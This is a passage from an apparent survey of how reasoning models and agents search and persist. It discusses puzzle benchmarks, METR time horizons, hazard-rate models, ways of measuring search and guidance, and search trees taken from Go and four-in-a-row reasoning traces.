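The best-known evidence against persistence came from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.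 The models had up to 64,000 tokens per answer and 25 tries at each puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its reasoning traces, Claude often found the answer to easy puzzles early but went on to explore wrong ones. It found the answer to medium puzzles late, and on the hardest puzzles it often fixed on an early wrong answer and used the rest of its tokens on it.

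Critics replied that the tests had made some of these failures unavoidable. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calculated that if a model rewrote its whole list of moves at every step, the tokens it needed would grow with the square of the list's length. At ten tokens per move, the rate used in the paper's corrected version, the model would run out of its 64,000 tokens before finishing seven disks. But a model can write the list once, which takes only about 2,600 tokens for eight disks. Even a single list no longer fits from 13 disks upwards, so the token limit explains failures on the largest towers but not the collapse at around eight.

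The objection to River Crossing is stronger. Six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat, so giving up on those puzzles was right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test using only solvable versions, with up to 100 pairs. Four or five pairs with a three-person boat were the hardest, while a four-person boat made the puzzle easy for any number of pairs. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The original study still found a real weakness, because Claude failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, but almost always solved a five-disk tower, which needs 31.

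Another possibility was that the models lost track of where the disks were. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time, see the resulting position, and consult the full history of moves. The agents failed on smaller towers than the same models did when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They fell into loops, and with eight disks, an agent that returned to an earlier position repeated its previous moves about 40% of the time.

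Choosing legal moves at random would eventually solve the puzzle, but an agent that always responds to the same position in the same way can loop forever. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, on one game, so the 40% figure is rough, but the loops are clear evidence that an agent can have a record of its failures without using it.

### What newer models have overtaken

The strongest general conclusions from these studies no longer hold. Repetition was already becoming less common by early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model and found that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

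By September 2026, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were writing, on average, about 200 times as many tokens as the Apple tests allowed. o3-mini and its contemporaries reduced their effort as problems got harder, but reasoning models don't have to do this. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also counts against the idea that such models can't carry out long, exact procedures, although a proof checker was there to catch mistakes.

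Some weaknesses may remain when models work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still found that performance on River Crossing and similar puzzles declined rapidly as the puzzles became more complex. It is also hard to tell whether the newest models switch ideas too early, since the most direct experiment requires changing the probabilities of individual words, which the companies behind the leading models don't let outsiders do.

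### Improvement beyond the computation used in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) offers an explanation for the change. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training. Its performance might improve up to 100,000 tokens and then stop, or it might keep improving at a million or a billion. Tillman calls the second case *compute extrapolation*. He considers OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 examples of the first case, and thinks that companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields.

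Tillman sets the boundary at *N*, the amount of computation per task below which 99% of training computation took place, so that one very long training task doesn't change the classification. The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops improving. The *slope* compares the improvement beyond *N* with what the trend below *N* would predict. If the trend predicts a rise from 60% to 80% and the model reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5. He expects high ceilings to be easier to reach where a system can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and computer security.

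A persistent solver needs that ability too, because it has to know which partial results to keep. But compute extrapolation doesn't prove persistence. Tillman counts the number of agents in a trained team as one way to spend more computation, and a larger team can succeed more often by making more attempts. If a run at *N* succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred separate runs will include at least one success about 63% of the time. One run at a hundred times *N* has to beat that rate to show that the extra length has any advantage over repetition. Outsiders can't easily check even the first part of the claim, since they rarely know how much computation a company used per task in training.

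### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's *time horizon* measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. METR estimates that time for a set of software, machine learning and security tasks, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it doesn't measure how long the agent itself can persist. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

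METR's long tasks leave room for persistence. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand solvers could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. But the score depends on whether the agent finished, so a first-time success counts the same as one after ten failed repairs. An agent can therefore raise its time horizon by making fewer mistakes, without getting better at recovering from them.

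The estimates are also rough. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A later analysis by METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

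### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for METR's results, which is that an agent may have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

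The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step ruins the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If an agent's failure rate is constant, the work it has already done doesn't make it less likely to fail in the next minute.

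Hamilton (2026) tested this by adding a shape parameter, *k*, so that the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. He took this as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems along the way. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

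That may have been premature, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern. If an agent had a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the others, its failure rate would be constant within each task, but over the whole set it would fail 53% of tasks in the first hour and only 8% of the remaining tasks in the second. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. METR's own data contain such a mixture. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

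*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the problem is general. If the curve for a set of tasks has a fitted *k* of 0.6, the true value within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, including values above 1, where the agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. Repeated runs at the same task can narrow this range because they show how much the tasks differ. None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs gave clear evidence of a falling failure rate, and for some of the strongest models they pointed to a rising one.

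Those results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of it with a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The assumption failed for both models, so we can't tell from a time-horizon curve whether agents get better or worse at avoiding failure as they work. Recording whether each run is still correct at fixed points would help.

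Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long chain as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value. The model did better with this one verified result than with all its earlier work, and its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. The restart both shortened the list of numbers in the prompt and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

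## How large the search space is and how much of it was explored

To judge how selective a search was, we need to know how many candidates there were and how many the solver tried. In the eight queens puzzle, which has 92 solutions, the number of candidates depends on where the queens may be placed.

| Where the queens may stand | Placements | Chance that a random placement is a solution |
|---|---|---|
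| Any eight squares | 4,426,165,368 | 1 in 48 million |
| One queen in each row | 16,777,216 | 1 in 182,000 |
| One queen in each row and each column | 40,320 | 1 in 438 |

A random guess is about 110,000 times as likely to succeed under the last description of the puzzle as under the first. The improvement comes from reasoning that a solver who starts with the last description doesn't have to do.

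More reasoning can remove the need to search. If dividing *n* by 6 leaves a remainder other than 2 or 3, there is a simple solution for *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* board. Going down the rows, the queens go in columns 2, 4, 6 and so on, then in columns 1, 3, 5 and so on. Dividing a million by 6 leaves 4, so a program can use this rule to place a million queens without testing any squares.

### Counting nodes

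Many programs build candidate solutions piece by piece, so the search forms a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and its branches are the ways to extend it. A program expands a node when it generates those branches, and the number of nodes expanded is the simplest measure of how much searching it did.

Even this number depends on what one counts. The backtracking program for eight queens goes through 2,057 boards to find all 92 solutions, but it tests 15,720 squares and rejects most of them. If it tries the squares in each row from left to right and stops at the first solution, it places 113 queens and tests 876 squares.

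Node counts are most useful for comparing searches that differ only in their guidance. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write heuristics for a planning program, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. With the best of these heuristics, the program expanded fewer nodes on most problems than with either of two standard ones. The count leaves out the time spent evaluating the heuristic at each node and the search for the heuristic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 versions for each type of problem, and the researchers kept the one that expanded the fewest nodes on a small test problem.

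A deeper problem usually needs more nodes even when the guidance is equally good. The *effective branching factor* found in AI textbooks corrects for this. If a search generates *N* nodes after the starting one and finds a solution at depth *d*, the factor is the number *b* for which

*N* + 1 = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*.

The effective branching factor is the number of branches per node in a perfectly regular tree with the same depth and size as the search tree. A search that goes straight to a solution has a factor of 1. Backtracking through the whole eight queens tree gives about 2.4, while a program that tries all eight columns in every row and checks only full boards has a factor of 8. In chess, a similar calculation using only the positions at the end of the search shows that alpha-beta pruning can reduce 30 moves per position to the equivalent of about six.

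### Estimating a tree without searching it

Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, recalled waiting all night for a program to finish and then discovering that it would need about a million centuries. He had since worked out how to estimate the size of a search tree from random walks.

A walk starts at the top of the tree. At each node, the walker counts the legal continuations, picks one at random and moves on, without ever backing up. If the counts are *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, the estimated number of nodes is

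1 + *d*₁ + *d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ + ….

In the eight queens puzzle, suppose a random walk down the search tree puts the first seven queens in columns 1, 5, 8, 2, 4, 7 and 3. As the walk reaches each row, it finds 8, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 safe squares, so the estimated size of the tree is 1 + 8 + 48 + 144 + 288 + 576 + 576 + 576 = 2,217 nodes. A walk through columns 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7 and 4 gives an estimate of 1,353. The tree actually has 2,057 nodes.

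A single estimate can be far off, but the average over all possible walks is exactly right. A walk has one chance in *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ of reaching a particular node three levels down, and when it does, the formula counts that node as *d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ nodes, so the node adds exactly one to the average.

Knuth tested the method on a puzzle about the longest path a chess knight can take without crossing its own track. Single walks through the search tree gave estimates from 111 to 58.7 billion nodes. The average of a thousand walks was 3.12 billion, and a full search later found 3.14 billion. Vaisman and Kroese (2017), in *Stochastic Enumeration Method for Counting Trees*, warn that estimates can vary so much that the method stops being useful.

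Knuth's estimate was accurate, but it didn't show where the answer was. None of the thousand walks covered more than 27 squares, while the longest possible paths cover 36. Only eight of the 3.14 billion nodes were at that depth.

Knuth also described a trade-off that affects every node count, in which a stronger test at each node leaves fewer nodes but takes more computation. In a puzzle with four coloured cubes, each cube can stand in 24 ways, which gives 331,776 arrangements. Symmetry reduces these to 18,432, and a program that rejects a cube as soon as its colours clash with the earlier ones examines only 524 cases. A perfect test, able to tell whether a partial arrangement can be completed, would leave almost no search tree, but a node count would omit all the work done inside the test.

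### Measuring guidance in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. He divides the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one the system achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the target is half as large a share of the possible outcomes. A solution to the eight queens puzzle scores 25.5 bits if the queens can stand on any eight squares, and 8.8 bits if each row and column must have one.

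A commenter named Tim objected on *Measuring Optimization Power* that the measure doesn't count the number of trials. A program that tests random placements until one works scores the same 25.5 bits as a person who deduces a solution. In another discussion, *how to measure optimisation power*, a commenter replied that the measure already accounts for the computation used, because a system that wastes its resources achieves nothing. But then waste lowers the score only if it causes failure, so a solver that succeeded on its first try scores the same as one that needed a billion.

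Applying the same idea to single guesses solves this problem. Let *p* be the chance that the solver's next candidate is correct, and *u* the chance for a candidate picked uniformly at random. The solver's guidance in bits is then

log₂(*p*/*u*).

A blind guesser has zero bits of guidance. Each additional bit halves the number of candidates a solver can expect to try, so ten bits reduce that number about a thousandfold. Suppose one in 20 of a solver's placements of the eight queens is correct. Its guidance is 21.2 bits compared with choosing any eight squares at random, but only 4.5 bits compared with randomly choosing one square per row and column. The 16.7-bit difference comes from knowing that no two queens can share a row or column.

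Another reader, Toby, gave an example suggesting that uniform guessing is a poor baseline. One task is to write ten million binary digits with no two neighbours equal. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other is to write ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song in MP3 format. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although most people would find the song much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits are easy only for someone who sees that a short program can produce them. A solver who could only submit guesses and hear whether they were right would find that task harder.

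Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, had developed a measure that takes short programs into account. The cost of producing an answer with a program that is *L* bits long and runs for *t* steps is

*L* + log₂ *t*.

The work needed to reach an answer is the work needed to find and run the easiest program that produces it. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs a searcher has to consider, so it adds as much work as doubling the running time. A program for the alternating digits might be a hundred bits long, and running it for ten million steps adds the equivalent of only 23 more bits. Nobody knows of a comparably short program for a good song.

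The same trade-off applies to the queens. Listing the columns for a million queens takes about 20 million bits, while the rule about even and odd columns is very short and runs quickly. For eight queens, though, the list takes only 24 bits, less than any program that searches for it. Storing that answer is the most efficient way to produce it, so Levin's measure can favour recall. The measure is based on the most efficient way to produce an answer, which may not be how the solver found it.

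### How much a solver has to learn

Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, relate success to the information a solver gathers. Suppose that *N* answers are equally likely at the start, and let *I* be the information about the correct one in the record of the search. They show that

probability of success ≤ (*I* + log 2)/log *N*.

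With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is one bit. If there are 2^40 possible answers, about a trillion, the solver starts with 40 bits of uncertainty. To succeed half the time, it must gather at least 19 bits, because (19 + 1)/40 is 50%.

The proof limits how uncertain a successful solver can still be. For someone who has read the record and knows which answer the solver chose, learning whether that answer is right settles at most one bit. If it is right, no uncertainty remains, and if it is wrong, at most 40 bits remain. With a 50% chance of each, the uncertainty left is at most 1 + 20 = 21 bits, so the record must have supplied at least 19 of the original 40.

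Brute force also satisfies this bound. A program that tests half of the trillion candidates, about 550 billion, has a 50% chance of success and gathers 20.5 bits on average. A solver who could halve the list with each yes-or-no question would have two candidates left after 39 questions, and so the same 50% chance of picking the right one. Almost every failed test rules out only one candidate, while each question rules out half of those that remain.

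Astorga and colleagues make the same point by assuming a limit on the information gained per step. If each step provides at most b bits, the solver needs at least 19/b steps to reach a 50% success rate. As the space grows, the solver must take more steps or learn more from each one to maintain its success rate.

The bound doesn't account for how hard it is to use the information. RSA-260, the 260-digit number in the factoring challenge, determines its two prime factors. Anyone who has read the number therefore has all the information needed to find them, and the bound allows guaranteed success, but they lack a fast way to compute the factors. Much of mathematics is like this, since the axioms and the statement of a problem often determine the answer.

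### A branching factor based on success

Astorga and colleagues also define an effective branching factor, but it is a different quantity from the textbook one. If a search with a budget of *B* candidates succeeds with probability *p*_hit, their factor is

1/[1 − (1 − *p*_hit)^(1/*B*)].

This factor comes from solving the pass@k formula for the chance of success that each independent guess would need to match the search, then taking the reciprocal. A search that succeeds half the time with a budget of 64 candidates has a factor of about 93, so it does as well as 64 independent guesses that each have a 1 in 93 chance of being right.

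The success-based factor describes complete candidates, while the textbook factor describes the choices at each step. For random placements of eight queens with one per row and column, the success-based factor is 438, which is equivalent to about 2.1 options for each of the eight rows.

A blind search can also get a very good score on the success-based factor if its budget is large enough. In the remainder puzzle, with its hundred candidates, a solver who guesses at random and crosses off each failure has a factor of 100 with one guess, 73 with 50 guesses, and 22 with 99. With a hundred guesses, success is certain and the factor is 1, the same as for a solver who always knows the answer. The factor therefore works only when the budget is small compared with the space, and it compares two solvers fairly only when they have the same budget.

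Astorga and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to propose steps in four kinds of problem, including packing the most valuable items within a weight limit and assigning people to roles without conflicts. One search program used Monte Carlo tree search, which returns more often to partial solutions that have led to good results. The other used beam search, which keeps several promising partial solutions at each stage. Both programs used a checker to discard illegal steps and a procedure to merge answers that described the same step in different words. The researchers counted a solution as good if its value was within 5% of the best known, and measured the branching factor with and without the checker and merging procedure.

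| Search | Both aids | No checker | Neither aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 15 | 26 | 25 |
| Beam search | 13 | 53 | 83 |

The checker clearly helped, and for the tree search it also raised the share of runs that ended in a legal solution from 16% to 73%. The value of merging duplicates is less clear, because merging made no difference to the tree search without the checker, and the experiment didn't test the checker without merging. The beam search results without the checker, both with and without merging, have wide margins of error.

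These numbers also depend on how the researchers averaged them. With both aids, the tree search ran 20 times on each of 4,000 problems, and 9,743 of the 80,000 runs ended in a good solution. That is one in 8.2, but the reported factor is 15 because the averaging method gives more weight to hard problems. The researchers also added half a success to each problem's count to avoid dividing by zero, so a problem on which all 20 runs failed gets a factor of 42, even if the true chance of success is one in a million.

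A conventional solver that searched the same problems exhaustively had a branching factor of 520, but it ran faster than the language model. Poorly guided search can be faster when each candidate takes very little computation. Astorga and colleagues note that none of these branching factors measures *I* or *N*, so the experiments do not test their bound.

### What guidance consists of

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, limits what any search method can do without information about the problem. If every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates is equally likely, all methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average, because the scores already seen don't help predict the scores of untested candidates.

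Suppose a prize is in one of a hundred boxes. If every box is equally likely to hold it, finding it takes 50.5 openings on average, whatever the order. Opening the even-numbered boxes first takes 25.5 on average if the prize is in one of them and 75.5 if it isn't. That order helps only if the prize is more likely to be in an even-numbered box.

Guidance is information that makes some candidates more likely than others, and it helps only if it is correct for the problem. It can come from the problem statement, what the solver learned earlier, or the results of its own trials. The burglar in Simon's example could open the safe in about 500 tries because each dial clicked at its correct setting. If the dials clicked at random, listening would not help.

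Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of a formal measure of intelligence, which scores a system on its performance across many environments. If all environments have equal weight, every system gets the same score, so a score for general problem-solving is informative only if it gives more weight to some kinds of problem than to others.

General methods can still be useful in practice, because the theorem averages over every possible list of scores, and almost all of those lists have no pattern. The problems that people care about usually do. For example, a small change to a program usually causes only a small change in its speed. A model can learn such patterns in training and use them on new problems. But the theorem applies to memorised answers as well as to reasoning, so a large number of bits of guidance doesn't show whether memory or reasoning supplied them.

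### Problems without a fixed search space

A proof can be of any length, so there are infinitely many candidates, and any finite search explores 0% of them. Setting a maximum length makes the space finite, but its size then depends on an arbitrary choice. With 100 symbols, there are 10^2,000 strings of 1,000 characters and 10^4,000 strings of 2,000. If a proof fits within 1,000 characters, doubling the limit hardly makes it harder to find for someone who tries short proofs first. Tim made a similar objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, that someone looking for the shortest program that does a task can't know how much of the space they will have to search until they find the program.

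An infinite list also has no uniform distribution, so there is no natural blind guesser to compare a solver with. Random strings of characters are a poor substitute, because a 2,000-character proof would score up to 13,000 bits against them, much of it for correct spelling and grammar.

A more useful comparison is between two real solvers, such as a model with notes from a failed run and the same model without them. If the notes raise the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 8%, that is an eightfold gain, or three bits, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the size of the search space. But estimating those chances takes many runs and some successes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a single success by a large group of agents, which isn't enough to estimate either chance.

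Attempts are also difficult to count because many may be nearly the same. Even the eight queens puzzle has 92 solutions, or 12 if we treat rotations and reflections of a board as the same solution. Astorga and colleagues could merge duplicates automatically because each step in their problems was a definite action, such as adding a particular item. There is no such procedure for ideas in mathematics. Two constructions that differ only in one constant might be the same idea, or the constant might be what makes one of them work.

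Many attempts can explore little more than a single attempt if they are near-duplicates. Astorga and colleagues trained a Llama model to choose good steps when assigning people to roles. On the easiest level, its success rate rose from 30% to 47% with one try but fell from 91% to 56% with eight. After training, seven more tries added only nine percentage points, which suggests that the model had begun to repeat itself. The same training improved a Qwen model of similar size on both measures, so this effect is not inevitable. For proofs, researchers can compare the arguments found in repeated runs, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

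The number of tokens a system writes is not a reliable measure of how many candidates it tried. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. That would be 10,000 serious attempts at a construction if each took 13 million tokens, or 13 million attempts if each took 10,000. An estimate based on tokens can be too high, because the total also includes messages, checks and notes, or too low, because a program of a few hundred tokens can test a billion candidates.

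Part of the search may also take place inside the neural network, without appearing in the text. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, looks ahead even when it chooses a move without a separate search. From the network's internal activity in selected positions, they could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. This is an example of Knuth's trade-off, with more computation at each node and fewer nodes to count. If a language model immediately writes down a correct construction, an outside observer counts one candidate, whether the network compared many options internally or remembered the answer.

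## Reading the search from a model's written reasoning

Many reasoning models write down at least part of their search, and researchers can turn that text into a tree. This works best for board games, where each option is a definite move. The starting position is the root, each move the model considers is a node, and each judgment that ends a line of play is a leaf. When the model returns to a move it had set aside, the researchers record a backtrack.

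Suppose a model playing Black writes that it could play at A, but White would answer at B and win. It then writes that it could play at C instead and would be safe after White plays D and Black plays E. Finally, it returns to A and writes that White might also answer at F, with an unclear result. If each move and each judgment counts as a node, five of the nine nodes are in the A branch (three moves and two judgments) and four are in the C branch (three moves and one judgment).

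Another language model usually converts the trace into a tree, and it needs strict rules because traces are long and repetitive. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the trees. A move that the trace only mentions gets no node. A move repeated at the same point in the same line counts once, but it counts again in a different line. Two human experts checked the trees from 300 responses against the original text. They accepted 98% of the lists of first moves and 93% of the final judgments, which were harder to classify because models often hedge.

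### Go problems with known answers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a life-and-death problem, the solver sees a local fight and must find the first move that saves or kills a group. Bai and colleagues used 600 of these problems, split evenly among easy, medium and hard. The main line of the solution averages about three moves for easy problems and 12 for hard ones.

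Each solver faced the problems in two forms. In one, it chose between four first moves, which were the right one and three plausible moves close to it. In the other, it saw only the board and had to think of the first move itself. Bai and colleagues then scored the tree from each trace with the formula

SearchE = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − SWR) + 0.3 × SFH + 0.2 × (1 − SCR)).

The search waste ratio (SWR) is the share of nodes that belong to wrong first moves. Search first hit (SFH) is 1 if the solver explored the right first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. Search correct rank (SCR) is the number of first moves the solver tried before the right one, divided by the total number it tried, or 1 if it never tried the right one.

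Suppose a solver tries four moves, the right one second, and spends 60% of its nodes on the right move. Its waste ratio is 0.4, so it gets 50 × 0.6 = 30 points. It gets no points for a first hit because it tried a wrong move first. Its SCR is 1/4, which adds 20 × 0.75 = 15 points, for a total score of 45. If it had tried the right move first and divided its nodes the same way, it would have scored 80.

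Two Go programs served as comparisons. One was a blind tree search, which starts with no preference between moves and plays out 200 continuations. It returns more often to moves that have done well, so it isn't strictly brute force, but 200 trials provide little information when there are dozens of moves to choose from. The other was KataGo, a strong Go engine whose neural network suggests promising moves, also limited to 200 trials. The table gives some of the scores on the open board and, in brackets, the share of problems for which each solver chose the right first move.

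| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind tree search | 13.1 (5%) | 14.1 (1%) | 13.4 (1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.1 (17%) | 7.6 (8%) | 7.6 (5%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.4 (28%) | 12.0 (11%) | 10.4 (4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6 (65%) | 16.1 (21%) | 15.4 (19%) |
| KataGo | 53.3 (49%) | 47.8 (46%) | 41.5 (43%) |

On the easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between blind search and KataGo. Gemini found the right move more often than KataGo, perhaps because KataGo plays to win the whole game and may prefer a big move elsewhere on the board. On the hard problems, Gemini scored above blind search, and the other eight language models scored below it.

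Kimi wrote about 32,000 tokens on each hard problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced that text to a tree of 27 nodes. The tree's deepest branches were about five steps long, less than half the length of a typical solution, and its effective branching factor was about 1.6. A factor that low would indicate excellent guidance if the search had found the answer, but Kimi's search usually didn't find it.

### What the Go score measures

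The low scores on hard problems don't mean that the models searched worse than a blind program, because 12.4 of the blind program's 13.4 points on those problems came from the rank term. The blind program eventually visits almost every move, so the right one falls somewhere in the middle of a long list and earns about half the available points. Kimi considered seven or eight first moves per problem and got no points when the right one wasn't among them. Without the rank term, Kimi leads by 5.4 points to 1.0, and it also found the right move about four times as often.

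The rank also means something slightly different for the two kinds of solver. For a language model, it reflects the order in which moves appear in the trace. For the Go programs, Bai and colleagues took it from the final ranking of moves after all 200 trials.

For the results with four offered moves, a simpler baseline is a solver that tries the moves in random order and spends the same effort on each. It scores 32.5 on average. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the easy problems, every language model scored between 30 and 40. On the medium and hard problems, the models chose the right move 22% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of these results may have little to do with search. In failed attempts on the open board, Bai and colleagues found models misreading coordinates and losing track of the stones, so some of the trees describe positions that weren't on the board.

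The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are a matter of judgment. Bai and colleagues tried four other sets of weights, and the score still correlated with accuracy at between 0.87 and 0.92. But a model rarely answers with a move it hasn't considered, so the score would rise with accuracy under almost any weighting of these three quantities, and the check doesn't show that the chosen weights describe good search.

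These scores can also penalise persistence. A solver that refutes three wrong moves and then finds the right one, spending equal effort on each, scores 17.5, even if every refutation taught it something about the position. A solver that remembers the answer and considers nothing else scores 100. The score therefore measures selectivity, but it does not distinguish knowledge from recall or show whether the solver learned from its failures.

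Bai and colleagues tested for memorised answers by rotating, mirroring or recolouring the boards in ways that left the problem unchanged. After a half-turn, the models gave the matching answer only 60% of the time. This suggests their choices depended on how the board looked, but the test used only ten problems per model, and a model can be sensitive to orientation without having memorised anything.

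The models tested are no longer the strongest, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The scores show how some weaker models searched, but they aren't enough to determine how the agents behind the 2026 proofs searched.

### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

A tree shows where a model spent its effort, but not whether the model used what it found. Chen, Li and colleagues investigated this with a simpler game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (May 2026). In their version of four-in-a-row, players take turns filling any empty square on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. They chose it partly because models have probably seen it much less in training than chess or Go. The paper covers a tournament of 1,404 games between 27 models. The researchers could read the full traces of 14 models, and had GPT-5 turn 9,696 of those traces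 into trees.

A ply is one move by one player. The longest lines of play in the models' written reasoning averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, depending on the model. An earlier study estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with experts looking further. That study inferred depth from the moves people chose, because researchers can't read a person's search tree. Inferring the models' depth in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

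Models with larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, searched more and won more at the higher of the two effort settings it played at. Across the models, breadth, meaning the number of first moves they considered, predicted which models won. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth, depth no longer helped to predict this. That result is tentative because it rests on only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

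Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the model's own tree. They scored positions by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row, and compared two ways of using those scores. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the end of every line and works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best option. The short-sighted rule scores only the position right after each first move. If the model's tree shows that a strong-looking move lets the opponent force a win several plies later, the full-tree rule predicts that the model will avoid that move, while the short-sighted rule may predict that the model will play it.

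The short-sighted rule made better predictions than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where only one rule was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. However, the short-sighted rule already looks ahead a little, because it counts the opponent's threats, and an opponent who has three in a row with an open square will win on the next move.

A rule can predict a model's move without describing how the model chose it, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces of three models and had each model choose a move again. Deleting the closing paragraphs, where the model confirms its decision, changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. When they also deleted everything about the chosen move, the models changed their move in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move instead had almost no effect.

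Chen and colleagues then put back the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, and the models changed their choice only 2.5% to 4.5% of the time. Putting back the deeper lines as well lowered this rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

The experiment is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the choice, but weaker evidence that the deep lines don't. A model might follow a long line, find that it wins, and write in a later paragraph that the first move is strong. If researchers delete the long line but keep the later paragraph, the model can still use that conclusion.

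The Go and four-in-a-row results both fit the idea that a solver first has to include a good move among those it considers, even though the better Go solvers concentrated on one move and the better four-in-a-row players considered more. In the open Go problems, the right move was often missing from the search tree, and a broader search makes that less likely.

### Brute force and insight on brainteasers

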